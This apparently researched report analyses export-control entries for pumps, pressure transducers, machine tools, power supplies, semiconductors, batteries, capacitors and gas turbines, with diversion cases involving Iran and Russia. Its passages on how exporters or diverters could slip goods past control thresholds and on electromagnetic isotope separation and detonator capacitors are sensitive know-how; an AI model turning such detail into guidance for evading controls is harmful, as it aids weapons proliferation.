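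A scroll pump traps gas in crescent-shaped pockets between two interleaved spirals. One spiral orbits the other without rotating, and the pockets shrink as they move towards the outlet. In a bellows-sealed model, a flexible metal bellows separates the gas from the lubricated parts and the outside air. This separation is necessary for uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture to form corrosive hydrogen fluoride and solid deposits, and also attacks ordinary lubricating oil.

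The bellows requirement probably narrows this entry more than the materials requirement does. Aluminium and stainless steel are common choices for pumps of this kind, so few makers would have used anything else. An ordinary air conditioner's scroll compressor lets refrigerant mix with its lubricating oil, so it falls outside the entry whatever metal it contains.

### Pressure transducers

A pressure transducer converts a pressure measurement into a signal. Entry 3.A.7 covers only transducers that can measure absolute pressure, which is pressure relative to a perfect vacuum. It excludes tyre gauges and other instruments that measure pressure relative to the surrounding air.

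The pressure-sensing part must be made of, or protected by, aluminium, an aluminium alloy, aluminium oxide, nickel, a nickel alloy with more than 60% nickel, or a fully fluorinated polymer. The same condition applies to any seals that are essential to the sensing part and touch the gas. Stainless steel is not on this list, although it is on the one for scroll pumps. A transducer that measures pressure through a bare stainless-steel diaphragm, as many industrial models do, is therefore unlisted however accurate it is.

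The accuracy condition depends on the instrument's full scale, the highest pressure it can measure:

- below 13 kilopascals (kPa), about an eighth of atmospheric pressure, the error must be smaller than 1% of full scale;
- at 13 kPa or above, the error must be smaller than 130 pascals when the instrument measures a pressure of 13 kPa.

One per cent of 13 kPa is 130 pascals, so the two limits are equal for a transducer with a full scale of 13 kPa. A transducer with a full scale of 100 kPa and an error of 0.5% of full scale could be wrong by 500 pascals at 13 kPa, so it is not listed. It would be listed if its error were 0.1%, or 100 pascals. Without the second limit, a maker could have avoided the entry by extending the range of an accurate instrument slightly past 13 kPa.

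### Chemical pumps

Materials matter most in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026). Its pump entry covers vacuum pumps with a maximum flow above 5 cubic metres an hour, and multiple-seal or seal-less pumps with a maximum flow above 0.6 cubic metres an hour. These limits exclude very few pumps, since the lower one is ten litres a minute, roughly what a kitchen tap delivers.

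The reference to seals excludes many more pumps. In a typical centrifugal pump, the motor's shaft enters the pump body through a seal that can leak. The U.S. Department of Energy's guide marks this type as not controlled. A seal-less pump turns its impeller through a magnetic field, or encloses the motor together with the pump, so toxic liquid cannot leak out along the shaft. Makers of ordinary solvents and acids buy such pumps to prevent leaks, as a chemical weapons programme would.

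All surfaces that touch the chemicals must also be made of one of eleven kinds of material, including glass, graphite, titanium, tantalum, fluoropolymers, alloys with more than 40% nickel, and alloys with more than 25% nickel and 20% chromium. The alloy thresholds leave a great deal of trade uncontrolled. Common grades of stainless steel contain roughly 8 to 14% nickel, so a stainless-steel dairy pump is unlisted even if it has no seals. The Group applies similar lists of materials to valves, storage tanks and heat exchangers.

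Because of the word "all", a manufacturer can take a pump off the list by making a single wetted part from ordinary steel. Under a general note, however, the materials of gaskets, seals, screws and washers do not affect a product's status if the parts are designed to be interchangeable. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid control would be to fit a rubber gasket and leave the buyer to replace it. The valve entry has a similar safeguard for valves whose closing part is interchangeable.

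The pump entry also names the parts it covers, such as casings, liners, impellers and rotors designed for these pumps. An exporter of spare impellers can therefore tell much more easily whether they are controlled than under the NSG's dual-use list, which does not define component parts.

The equipment list ends with an exclusion for equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing, papermaking or water purification, but it applies only if the design also makes the equipment unsuitable for chemical weapons agents or the chemicals the Group controls. A pump doesn't qualify merely because it is sold to a waterworks. This test is stricter than the NSG's exclusion for hospital magnets, which depends partly on the sale.

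A government can also control pumps almost regardless of their specifications if it has little trade to lose. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the United States controls exports to North Korea of any pump designed for industrial service and for use with an electric motor of 5 horsepower or more. If such an entry applied to every destination, it would stop shipments to waterworks and paper mills worldwide while officials processed the license applications.

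### Why materials work, and where they fail

Material is a useful control parameter when the sensitive use needs corrosion resistance and most other buyers have no reason to pay for it. A factory that pumps clean water will seldom order a pump made of a nickel alloy or tantalum, because it costs far more than one made of cast iron. The argument is weaker for aluminium, which many buyers choose because it is cheap and light.

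A limit on materials also makes it harder to sell a below-threshold version that keeps the sensitive capability. A pressure transducer made from a material outside the entry may corrode in uranium hexafluoride or give false readings, and the buyer can't restore its corrosion resistance with a software key.

Officials have more trouble checking materials than dimensions. A white fluoropolymer lining may be visible at a pump's ports, as in one of the guide's photographs. But nobody can tell an alloy with 35% nickel from one with 45% by looking, so in practice officials depend on the manufacturer's data sheet.

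The larger problem is that some civilian industries need the same corrosion resistance. Chipmakers etch silicon and clean their equipment with fluorine compounds, including chlorine trifluoride, one of the gases the Normetex pump handles. King's College London's *Preventing the diversion of sensitive vacuum measuring equipment* (2014) says that the semiconductor, pharmaceutical and advanced coating industries use capacitance manometers, a type of pressure transducer, to measure near-vacuum pressures. These customers will pay for corrosion resistance and accuracy. Neither condition in 3.A.7 can distinguish them from an enrichment plant, so the licensing office has to examine the buyer.

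### Transducers diverted through Shanghai

King's College London cites the manometers made by MKS Instruments of Massachusetts as perhaps the best example of a dual-use product without which some forms of enrichment could falter. Fewer than ten firms in the world make such transducers, according to The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016), so officials had few suppliers to watch. They also had a precise control-list entry to apply. Even so, employees at the company's Shanghai sales subsidiary helped divert transducers for years, largely with valid-looking US export licences.

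Two prosecutions followed, the first against Qiang Hu, the Shanghai sales manager. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) describes a complaint alleging that from 2007 Hu and others sent thousands of transducers to unauthorised users in China. They allegedly shipped some under licences issued for genuine MKS customers, then delivered them to someone else. For others, they allegedly obtained licences in the name of a front company.

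Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012), a lawyer's reading of the supporting affidavit, adds that Hu used customers' licences with unused quantities. Goods worth $4.5 million allegedly went to a single front company. Hu later pleaded guilty to using false end-user information to deliver more than $6.5 million worth of transducers, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* (2016) records a 34-month prison sentence and bars Hu from dealing in US exports until July 2024.

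The second case involved Iran's enrichment programme. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, had allegedly sold Chinese-made parts to an Iranian buyer since 2005. According to the Wisconsin Project's account of court papers, in February 2009 the buyer wanted better transducers, made by either MKS or the British firm Edwards, and the company he was buying for specified an MKS model number. An employee of MKS Shanghai set up two shell companies to pose as the end-users. Others put the names of real Chinese companies on purchase orders to the American head office, which unknowingly used this false information to apply for licences from the US Department of Commerce.

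Once the transducers reached China, Cheng removed their serial numbers in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone and sent the devices on to Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*. Cheng admitted in court to causing the export of 185 transducers in 2009. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods* puts the total for 2009 to 2011 at 1,185. Prosecutors did not target MKS, which cooperated with the investigation. A published photograph shows MKS transducers on centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant, but it can't show which supplier they came through.

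The entry covered the right goods in both cases. MKS knew that its transducers needed licences and applied for them, and the Iranian customer's request for a particular controlled model suggests that 3.A.7 describes the equipment that buyers for an enrichment programme look for. The failure came afterwards, when the Commerce Department had to assess end-users named by the same sales office that was diverting the goods. A tighter accuracy limit or a longer list of materials would have made no difference.

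The entry may, however, have created some of the demand for Hu's services. In emails cited in the affidavit, Hu suggested that the export process was too cumbersome and expensive for customers who needed only a few transducers. Export Law Blog notes that, with one exception, the affidavit did not allege that the real users would have been refused licences. Some may simply have been factories avoiding paperwork. Exempting small orders would help such buyers, but it would also have helped Cheng, whose transducers went to Tehran in small batches. They cost less than about $1,800 each and were easy to forward. A Normetex 600, at 4.8 tonnes and 2.9 metres high, would be much harder to forward unnoticed.

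By 2014 MKS had voluntarily adopted "Controlled Delivery", also called the Direct Factory Shipment Program, to reduce the risk of diversion.

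## Machine tools and the measurement of accuracy

Machine tools cut solid material, usually metal, into precise shapes. A turning machine, or lathe, spins the workpiece against a cutter to make round parts. A milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the workpiece, and a grinding machine removes much thinner layers with an abrasive wheel. A pump's materials give some clue to the gas it will carry, but the same mill can cut both shoe moulds and missile parts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore lists machine tools by how precisely they move and in how many directions.

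### Axes and contouring

An axis is one direction of controlled movement. A basic milling machine has three linear axes: left and right (x), forwards and backwards (y), and up and down (z). A typical five-axis machine adds two rotary axes, which tilt or turn the cutter or the workpiece. In simultaneous contouring control, a computer moves several axes at once and keeps adjusting their speeds so the cutter follows a curve. A ship's propeller is hard to cut any other way because its blades twist, so the cutter's angle has to change as it moves.

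Civilian factories often buy five-axis machines to save time and avoid errors. The operator no longer has to stop and reposition the workpiece or move it to another machine, as Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009) explain in *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, a US Commerce Department study. The uses named in US licence applications included making moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle.

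Positioning accuracy describes how close an axis comes to the position the computer sends it to. If the computer sends the axis to 300 mm and it stops at 300.002 mm, the deviation is 2 micrometres (µm), or two thousandths of a millimetre. A human hair is roughly 70 µm thick.

### The conditions in 1.B.2

Entry 1.B.2 covers machine tools for cutting metals, ceramics or composites that "can be equipped with" electronics for simultaneous contouring in two or more axes, according to the maker's specifications. A maker therefore can't avoid the entry by shipping the machine without its controller. In the July 2023 text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets these limits:

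| Type of machine | Accuracy along any linear axis | Other ways to be listed |
|---|---|---|
| Turning, for diameters above 35 mm | Better than 6 µm | None |
| Milling | Better than 6 µm | Two or more contouring rotary axes, or five or more coordinated axes |
| Grinding | Better than 4 µm | Two or more contouring rotary axes, or five or more coordinated axes |
| Electrical discharge, except wire type (erodes metal with sparks) | No limit | Two or more contouring rotary axes |

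The magnet and converter entries list a product only if it meets every condition, but a mill needs to meet only one. A three-axis mill with an accuracy of 5 µm is listed, and so is a five-axis mill with an accuracy of 20 µm. Alternative conditions make below-threshold versions harder to design, because the product has to fall outside all of them, but they also cover far more ordinary trade.

The two conditions on axes overlap, since an ordinary five-axis mill already has two rotary axes. Members added the five-axis condition later to reflect new technology, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2006). It matters for machines such as hexapods, which move the tool on six legs of variable length and may have no rotary axis.

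The entry excludes special-purpose machines limited to making gears, crankshafts or camshafts, tools or cutters, or extruder worms (the screws that push plastic through a die). "Limited to" refers to what the machine can do, so a general-purpose mill sold to a crankshaft factory stays listed.

Other exclusions depend on measurements. One exempts mills with an x-axis longer than 2 m and an accuracy on that axis worse than 30 µm, even if they have five axes. Another exempts bar lathes that can take only rods up to 42 mm in diameter and can't hold a workpiece in a chuck.

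### How to measure 6 micrometres

The NSG relies on ISO 230-2, an international standard for testing machine tools, and still cites the 1988 edition. A technician sends an axis to a series of target positions several times from each direction, and measures where it stops, usually with a laser. For each target and direction, the technician calculates the average deviation and the standard deviation, which describes how much the stopping points scatter. The accuracy, A, is then:

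A = highest value of (average + 3 × standard deviation) − lowest value of (average − 3 × standard deviation)

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical three-axis mill. It uses three targets, fewer than a real test would. All figures except the targets are in micrometres.

| Target and direction | Average | Standard deviation | Average + 3 s.d. | Average − 3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm, from the left | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **−3.0** |
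| 100 mm, from the right | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 300 mm, from the left | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| 300 mm, from the right | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 500 mm, from the left | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| 500 mm, from the right | 1.8 | 0.6 | **3.6** | 0.0 |

The accuracy is 3.6 − (−3.0) = 6.6 µm. If the other linear axes are no better, the mill is unlisted.

The 1997 edition of the standard replaced the 3 in the formula with a 2, and later editions kept this change. The same measurements then give 3.0 − (−2.4) = 5.4 µm. An exporter who compares this figure with the NSG's threshold would wrongly conclude that the mill is listed. The UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025) has a footnote telling manufacturers who use the 1997 or 2006 edition to consult the authorities.

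Brochures can be even more confusing. Watts and colleagues found one five-axis model with an advertised accuracy of 8 µm under ISO 230-2 and 4 µm under a Japanese standard. Another was advertised at 3 µm under the Japanese standard and 10 µm under a German one. Changing the multiplier from 3 to 2 reduces a result by at most a third, so the makers must also have tested or reported their machines differently.

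Temperature also affects the measurement, because steel expands by about 12 µm per metre for each degree Celsius. One degree of warming lengthens half a metre of steel by 6 µm, which equals the threshold. The NSG requires the machine and the measuring equipment to stay at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it. The measuring equipment must also be at least four times as accurate as the machine.

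### Stated accuracy for a whole model

Testing every machine this way would be slow and expensive, so a maker can establish a "stated accuracy" for a model. The maker tests five machines, calculates A for each axis, and averages the five results for each axis. National authorities have to accept the figures.

Suppose five mills of one model have x-axis accuracies of 5.6, 6.1, 6.4, 6.8 and 7.1 µm. The average is 6.4 µm, so none of the mills is listed because of this axis, including the one at 5.6 µm. The average is a reasonable compromise because buyers can't count on getting the best machine in a batch. But the NSG doesn't require makers to choose the machines at random, so a maker could pick five poor ones unless the authorities ask how it chose them.

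Builders also tend to improve their products. If an unlisted turning or milling model has a stated accuracy of 8 µm or better on any axis, the builder should reaffirm that accuracy every eighteen months. For grinding machines the cutoff is 6 µm. Each cutoff is 2 µm above the control threshold for that type of machine, so the reaffirmation covers models that a modest improvement could make subject to control.

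### Wassenaar's change to repeatability

Wassenaar also used positioning accuracy at first, and tightened its limit for lathes from 4.5 to 3.0 µm (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, Federal Register, 2013). In December 2014 its members switched to unidirectional positioning repeatability for turning, milling and grinding machines. This measures how closely an axis returns to the same place when it approaches from the same direction. Under the 2014 edition of ISO 230-2, it is four times the largest standard deviation at any target position, and exporters use the smaller of the values for the two directions. For the mill in the example, both directions give 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 µm.

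The main reason for the change was that repeatability is the best accuracy a machine can achieve, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). The agency also hoped to close a loophole involving compensation. Some of a machine's errors are the same every time, so a maker can measure them and program the controller to correct them. If the mill's controller removed every average deviation in the table, only the scatter would remain, and A would fall from 6.6 to 3.6 µm. The mill would then be listed, with no change to its mechanical parts.

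A supplier could export a machine without its error correction, so that it appears inaccurate, and let the buyer add the correction later. The NSG tries to prevent this by assessing accuracy "with all compensations available", but officials then have to know which corrections exist. Repeatability stays at 2.4 µm with or without the correction.

The new parameter created a problem for second-hand machines, because old specifications often omit repeatability. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests a rough conversion, in which accuracy is generally one to three times the repeatability figure.

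The agency doesn't count listed machines, but judging by the same ratio, the change probably removed more from the list than it added. A lathe at the old 3.0 µm accuracy limit would have a repeatability between 1 and 3 µm. The current repeatability limit for lathes is 0.9 µm, or 1.1 µm for axes of a metre or more, so most machines near the old limit would now be unlisted. A few others would have become listed because their repeatability was excellent but their accuracy was just outside the old limit.

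Members have since lowered the limit for short five-axis mills from 1.1 to 0.9 µm, which freed more of them from control. The limit is higher for longer machines, at 1.4 µm for axes of one to four metres and 6.0 µm for anything longer, because precision is harder to maintain over a long distance.

### One machine under two entries

The two regimes now give different results for the same products. The table compares these results for three hypothetical machines, none with an axis longer than a metre. The two mills have the measurements from the example, with full compensation.

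| Machine | NSG | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Three-axis mill, accuracy 3.6 µm, repeatability 2.4 µm | Listed, because its accuracy is better than 6 µm | Not listed, because an ordinary mill needs at least four axes |
| Five-axis mill, accuracy 3.6 µm, repeatability 2.4 µm | Listed, and would be at any accuracy | Not listed, because the limit is 0.9 µm |
| Two-axis lathe with a chuck, for parts up to 30 mm, repeatability 0.8 µm | Not listed, because it can't machine diameters above 35 mm | Listed |

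A British exporter needs a licence for all three. The UK has one entry for machines that meet Wassenaar's conditions (2B001) and another for the remaining machines that meet the NSG's (2B201). When one regime relaxes its entry, the exporter gains little if the other still lists the machine. For example, Wassenaar raised its precision requirement for five-axis mills, but the NSG still lists almost all of them.

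The difference matters more for China, which belongs to the NSG but not to Wassenaar. China has agreed to control exports of the five-axis mill but not of the small lathe.

### Foreign availability of five-axis machines

The foreign availability of five-axis machines, one of Wassenaar's criteria for listing, changed within about a decade. *Export Controls* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas's sale of machine tools to a Chinese state company. The licences covered ten five-axis machines, and GAO found that China had limited ability to make comparable ones.

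By 2009, Watts and colleagues had identified 20 Chinese companies making 112 five-axis models and 22 Taiwanese companies making 64. Brazil, India and Russia had one maker each. The Commerce Department concluded that certain mills and related machines of comparable quality were available to China and Taiwan in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective. It made no such finding for grinders, because it lacked the data.

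The study had less evidence on quality than on quantity. Accuracy figures with a named standard were available for only 23 of the 112 Chinese models, and most makers didn't state which edition of the standard they used. Among machines with less than two metres of travel, the Chinese models measured under ISO 230-2 had accuracies of 8 to 12 µm, compared with 3 to 35 µm for American ones. The study therefore showed that China could make five-axis machines of moderate accuracy, but not that it could match the best American ones.

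Many of these machines also depended on a foreign controller. The Siemens 840D, from Germany, was the most widely used among both Chinese and Western makers. Several Chinese companies made their own five-axis controllers, but the study doesn't compare their performance.

The department recommended adding an accuracy limit to the five-axis condition in both regimes. Wassenaar had one by 2015, but the NSG's 2023 text still had none. The 2009 figures are now out of date. Chinese machine tool exports grew by an average of 32% a year between 2002 and 2007, and Chinese makers have had seventeen years to improve since the study appeared.

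### Machine tools in Russia since 2022

Russia's arms industry depended heavily on imported machines when Russia invaded Ukraine. StateWatch's *Machines for War* cites an estimate by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation, that Russia had been importing 70 to 90% of its computer-controlled machine tools.

The EU banned deliveries of computer-controlled lathes and mills to Russia in 2022. *Sanktionsumgehung betreffend CNC- Fräs- und Drehmaschinen* (2025), guidance from Germany's economy ministry (BMWK), identifies the machines by customs code, regardless of their accuracy or number of axes. To tighten controls on a sanctioned country, the British schedule *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology* instead keeps the NSG's 1988 accuracy test but applies it to otherwise unlisted machines with an accuracy of 30 µm or better, a limit five times the normal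 threshold.

Russia continued to acquire machines between the start of 2023 and July 2024. Litnarovych's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions* reports that the Ukrainian council counted more than 22,000 machines in that period, worth $18.2 billion together with components and consumables. According to the Kyiv Post, the total included more than 10,000 computer-controlled machines worth $403 million.

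These categories don't separate listed machines from unlisted ones, but prices suggest that most of the 10,000 were simpler machines that neither regime would list because of their axes. They cost about $40,000 on average, whereas American users paid about $330,000 for a five-axis machine between 2005 and 2008. The comparison is rough, since importers may declare low values and Chinese machines may be cheaper.

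Customs codes don't show precisely what share of exports are five-axis machines. Watts and colleagues found that licensed exports of these machines made up only 2.5% of all US exports under the relevant codes in 2007, but this excludes five-axis machines sold to allies without a licence. Model numbers are more useful because an investigator can look up how many axes a model has and how accurate it is. In *Putting the Pieces Together*, the Washington research group C4ADS found model numbers for five-axis machines in Russian trade data on several cargoes. It believes the company Jacbac was a conduit for new machines from the EU.

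More recent accounts confirm that the trade continues but don't measure what share of the machines is listed. *Machine Tools and Sanctions* (2025), from Switzerland's economic affairs secretariat (SECO), reports cases of Swiss machines reaching prohibited users through third countries. ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders* reports that machines with controllers from Siemens and the Japanese company Fanuc were still appearing in large numbers at Russian plants and trade fairs in 2025 and 2026.

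The Russian case also shows that a high accuracy threshold, designed to control production of the weapon parts that are hardest to make, does little to limit mass production of simpler ones. The German ministry says Russia uses computer-controlled machines to make parts for tanks, artillery, drones and small arms, as well as ammunition in large quantities. Much of this work probably doesn't need an accuracy of 6 µm.

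### What accuracy and axes still distinguish

American makers have argued for decades that the export control on five-axis machine tools is out of date. *Export controls spin out of control*, an article in American Machinist, calls the five-axis machine a mature technology, then almost 40 years old, and describes its writer's decade of trying to convince Defense Department officials of this. It argues that denying China the technology will fail because America's allies see China as an attractive market.

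The sales figures support only part of this argument. US producers told the Commerce Department that export controls had cost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, mostly to China and Russia. But those sales often went to German and French companies, whose governments belong to the same regimes and control the same machines. Watts and colleagues found that Swiss companies typically waited two to four weeks for a licence, while American companies waited about three and a half months for exports to China. Faster licensing would have reduced these losses more than a different threshold would have.

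According to the Defense Department's list of critical military technologies, the products that need these machine tools include quiet submarine propellers, turbine blades, gyroscope parts and nuclear weapons. In two cases, Japanese companies or the Japanese government refused to sell five-axis machines to American buyers because the machines were intended for nuclear uses.

Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly describing different machines. The number of axes no longer identifies unusual equipment, and the NSG's unlimited five-axis condition covers many standard products. Very high precision is still harder to find outside the regimes, or at least was in 2009. But precision can't separate military buyers from civilian ones. In the Commerce Department's survey, 78% of users named precision or repeatability among their top five considerations when buying a five-axis machine.

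A better measurement might distinguish more clearly between machines. Accuracy along each linear axis doesn't show whether the axes are square to one another or how precisely the rotary axes turn, and both affect the finished part. Most makers and distributors in the Commerce Department's 2008 survey preferred volumetric accuracy, which measures errors throughout the machine's working space. So did the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department still used linear accuracy for its comparison because makers had no widely adopted standard for measuring volumetric accuracy.

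## Power and cooling equipment already on the lists

The regimes list certain power supplies, batteries, turbines and coolers, but no entry covers an ordinary transformer, diesel generator or water chiller. Power and cooling equipment has no common measure like precision in machine tools, so the drafters chose a different property to control for almost every product.

### Direct-current power supplies

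The grid supplies alternating current, and a factory that needs direct current converts it with a rectifier. Aluminium smelters and chlorine plants have some of the largest. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists two kinds of direct-current supply in its section on uranium isotope separation. In the July 2023 text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group gives each entry two conditions:

- 3.A.5, high-power supplies: able to produce 100 V or more at 500 A or more continuously for eight hours, with current or voltage stability better than 0.1% over eight hours;
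- 3.A.6, high-voltage supplies: able to produce 20 kV or more at 1 A or more continuously for eight hours, with the same stability.

Multiplying volts by amps gives minimum outputs of 50 and 20 kilowatts. These outputs are small for industry, and a motorway charger for electric cars can deliver several times as much. The lists therefore have to rely mainly on the stability condition to separate controlled equipment from ordinary industrial equipment.

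Neither entry names a process, but the figures fit electromagnetic separation, which needs both kinds of supply. A high-voltage supply accelerates uranium ions, and a high-power supply feeds a magnet that bends their path into a half circle. Heavier ions swing wider and land in a different collector:

diameter of the path = (2 ÷ magnetic field) × √(2 × mass × voltage ÷ charge)

Uranium-238 is 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, but its path is only 0.64% wider because the width varies with the square root of the mass. On a path 2 m across, the two isotopes land about 13 mm apart. The magnetic field is roughly proportional to the magnet's current, so a 0.1% drift in the current moves the landing points by 2 mm, and the collectors still work. A 1% drift moves them by 20 mm, and uranium-238 can end up in the collector meant for uranium-235. The same percentage drift in the accelerating voltage moves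 them half as far, because the width also varies with the square root of the voltage.

An aluminium smelter does not have this problem, because the amount of metal it makes depends on the total charge that passes through its cells. A 1% drift in current during a shift has almost no effect on its output. The output of a simple rectifier also follows the grid voltage, which can vary by several per cent in a day. The table applies the two entries to hypothetical power supplies.

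| Supply | Output | Drift over eight hours | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter rectifier | 1,000 V, 300,000 A (300 MW) | 1% (fails) | No |
| Electroplating rectifier | 12 V (fails), 5,000 A (60 kW) | 1% (fails) | No |
| Converter station on a long-distance power line | 500 kV, 2,000 A (1,000 MW) | 0.5% (fails) | No |
| Laboratory supply | 60 V (fails), 10 A (fails) | 0.01% | No |
| Supply for a research magnet | 150 V, 600 A (90 kW) | 0.02% | Yes, 3.A.5 |
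| Supply for an ion source | 30 kV, 2 A (60 kW) | 0.05% | Yes, 3.A.6 |

The converter station is 50,000 times as powerful as the smallest supply in 3.A.6, and it is unlisted only because its output drifts too much. Power doesn't determine which smaller supplies are listed either. A supply that produces 2,000 A at 50 V delivers twice the minimum power in 3.A.5 but does not meet the voltage condition.

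Eight hours is long enough to show whether a supply that holds steady for a minute drifts as its parts warm up. The Trigger List uses the same voltage, current and duration for supplies especially designed or prepared for electromagnetic separation, but requires stability better than 0.01%. The dual-use entries therefore also cover supplies that vary up to ten times as much.

Stability has two weaknesses as a control parameter. First, it depends largely on the control circuit, and good control circuits have become cheap. Smelting does not require greater stability, but makers of modern electronic power supplies may reach 0.1% without trying to. It is unclear whether the supplies in AI racks do. Second, a buyer can improve a power supply's stability. The list covers software that raises a frequency converter's performance above the control threshold, but the 2023 text has no matching entry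 for software that improves a power supply's stability.

### Power semiconductors and the exclusion for grid equipment

Power semiconductors are the electronic switches inside converters, chargers and drives. The EU added some to its control list in November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from an export compliance software company, places these in entry 3A501, one of the "500 series" entries that the EU adds without a consensus decision in the regimes.

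According to the National Law Review, the entry covers switches, diodes and modules that meet four conditions:

- a bandgap above 2.0 electronvolts;
- a rated junction temperature no higher than 215 °C;
- the ability to block more than 5,000 volts;
- the ability to carry more than 1 ampere.

The bandgap is the energy an electron needs to move freely through a material. It is about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon and above 3 in both silicon carbide and gallium nitride. The bandgap condition excludes every silicon device, whatever its voltage, including the switches in most long-distance power lines, some of which block more than 8,000 volts. The voltage condition then excludes most silicon carbide devices, such as those in electric cars, which typically block 650 or 1,200 volts.

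The EU's entry covers devices rated at 215 °C or below, whereas control lists normally pick out devices that tolerate more heat. It does so because an older Wassenaar entry, 3.A.1.h, already covers power semiconductors rated for internal temperatures above 215 °C, if they block more than 300 volts and carry more than 1 ampere. As a result, a silicon carbide switch that blocks 6,500 volts is now listed whatever its temperature rating.

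The two entries also have related exclusion notes. Wassenaar's note excludes devices incorporated into equipment designed for civil cars, railways or aircraft. The EU's note, as the National Law Review describes it, also excludes devices in equipment designed for power transmission and distribution or for energy conversion. This is the closest any current list comes to an exemption for ordinary trade in grid equipment.

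A German company that fits 6,500-volt silicon carbide modules into a converter for a foreign utility's power line can ship the converter without a licence for the modules. The same modules are listed if the company ships them separately, either as spares or to a foreign factory that assembles converters. The exclusion for hospital scanner magnets is broader, because it also covers magnets shipped separately when the documents link them to a scanner.

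An exporter can apply the grid exclusion without knowing the buyer, because it depends on what the surrounding equipment was designed for, which the maker can show from its own drawings and catalogue. The exclusion also puts the licence requirement where it does least harm to utilities, on a component that few firms make, without requiring one for the finished product.

"Energy conversion" is a loose term. Every converter, charger and motor drive converts energy in some sense, so a company could argue that almost any civil product qualifies. Governments will have to decide how far to accept that argument.

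The exclusion would also fail if copied into an entry aimed at AI facilities, because a data centre's transformers and power converters are civil equipment for distributing or converting power, just like a hospital's. The EU's note works because the listed component has sensitive uses outside civil power equipment. An entry for AI facilities would have to separate civil power equipment for those facilities from the rest, and the note has no wording for that.

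### Batteries and capacitors

Whether a rechargeable battery cell is listed depends on its energy density, the energy it stores per kilogram. Wassenaar's members control cells that store a lot of energy for their weight because a drone, a missile or a soldier has to carry them. Weight matters much less in stationary grid storage, so its makers mostly use cheaper, heavier chemistries with less than 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A shipping container with 5 megawatt-hours of such cells, which weigh about 29 tonnes at 170 watt-hours per kilogram, is therefore unlisted, but a single 50-gram cell can be listed if its energy density is high enough.

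The 2026 EU list raised the energy-density threshold from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, one of the changes that the National Law Review traces to decisions of the regimes. Its summary gives no reason for the increase, but the likely one is that commercial cells were approaching or passing the old figure. A threshold set above the best commercial products needs this kind of update, because it gradually starts to cover ordinary trade as those products improve.

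Wassenaar's entry covers cells, but a note exempts batteries, including single-cell batteries. As with power semiconductors, exporters need a licence for the component but not for the finished product. Because batteries are easy to take apart, this exemption weakens the control more than the one for power semiconductors does. The drafters apparently accepted this to avoid requiring licences for laptops and electric bicycles.

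Capacitors store electricity too, in much smaller amounts, and utilities install large banks of them to steady the grid. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists capacitors in its section on components for nuclear explosive devices, in which they fire detonators. Entry 6.A.4 covers capacitors that meet either of two sets of conditions. The first set requires a rating above 1.4 kilovolts, stored energy above 10 joules, capacitance above 0.5 microfarads and series inductance below 50 nanohenries.

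A capacitor stores energy equal to half its capacitance times the square of its voltage. At the voltage and capacitance limits of 1.4 kilovolts and 0.5 microfarads, it holds only 0.49 joules, far below the energy limit of 10 joules. Reaching 10 joules would take either about 10 microfarads at 1.4 kilovolts or about 6.3 kilovolts at 0.5 microfarads. A utility's capacitors can easily exceed all three limits, but they are unlisted because they don't meet the fourth condition, low inductance. Inductance slows the discharge, and a detonator needs all the energy within microseconds. Grid capacitors charge and discharge with the alternating current, 50 or 60 times a second, so their makers have little reason to pay for very low inductance.

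### Gas turbines

Gas turbines burn fuel in compressed air and use the hot gas to turn a shaft. Power stations, ships and aircraft use them, often with the same core engine. Wassenaar's entry 9.A.2 covers marine gas turbines that run on liquid fuel, have a maximum continuous power of 24,245 kilowatts or more, and burn no more than 0.219 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour at 35% of that power.

The second condition corresponds to an efficiency of about 38%, which is good for a turbine at full power and very good at a third of full power. Simple turbines waste a lot of fuel at part load. Warships spend most of their time cruising well below full speed, so an engine that stays efficient at low power, for instance by using its exhaust to preheat the incoming air, gives them more range. A power station can switch off whole units when demand falls, so its owner has less reason to buy such an engine.

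The entry covers only marine turbines, though a note extends it to industrial and aircraft-derived turbines adapted to propel a ship or generate its electricity. It does not cover the same engine on land, or a 500,000-kilowatt power-station turbine, whose output is about twenty times the threshold. No regime lists complete land-based turbines for generating electricity.

Wassenaar's entry 9.E.3 does, however, cover technology required to develop or produce certain turbine parts. These include the blades that face the hottest gas, if they are cast as a single crystal or with aligned crystals and can survive more than 400 hours at 1,000 °C under a stress of 200 megapascals. Both jet engines and the best power-station turbines use such blades.

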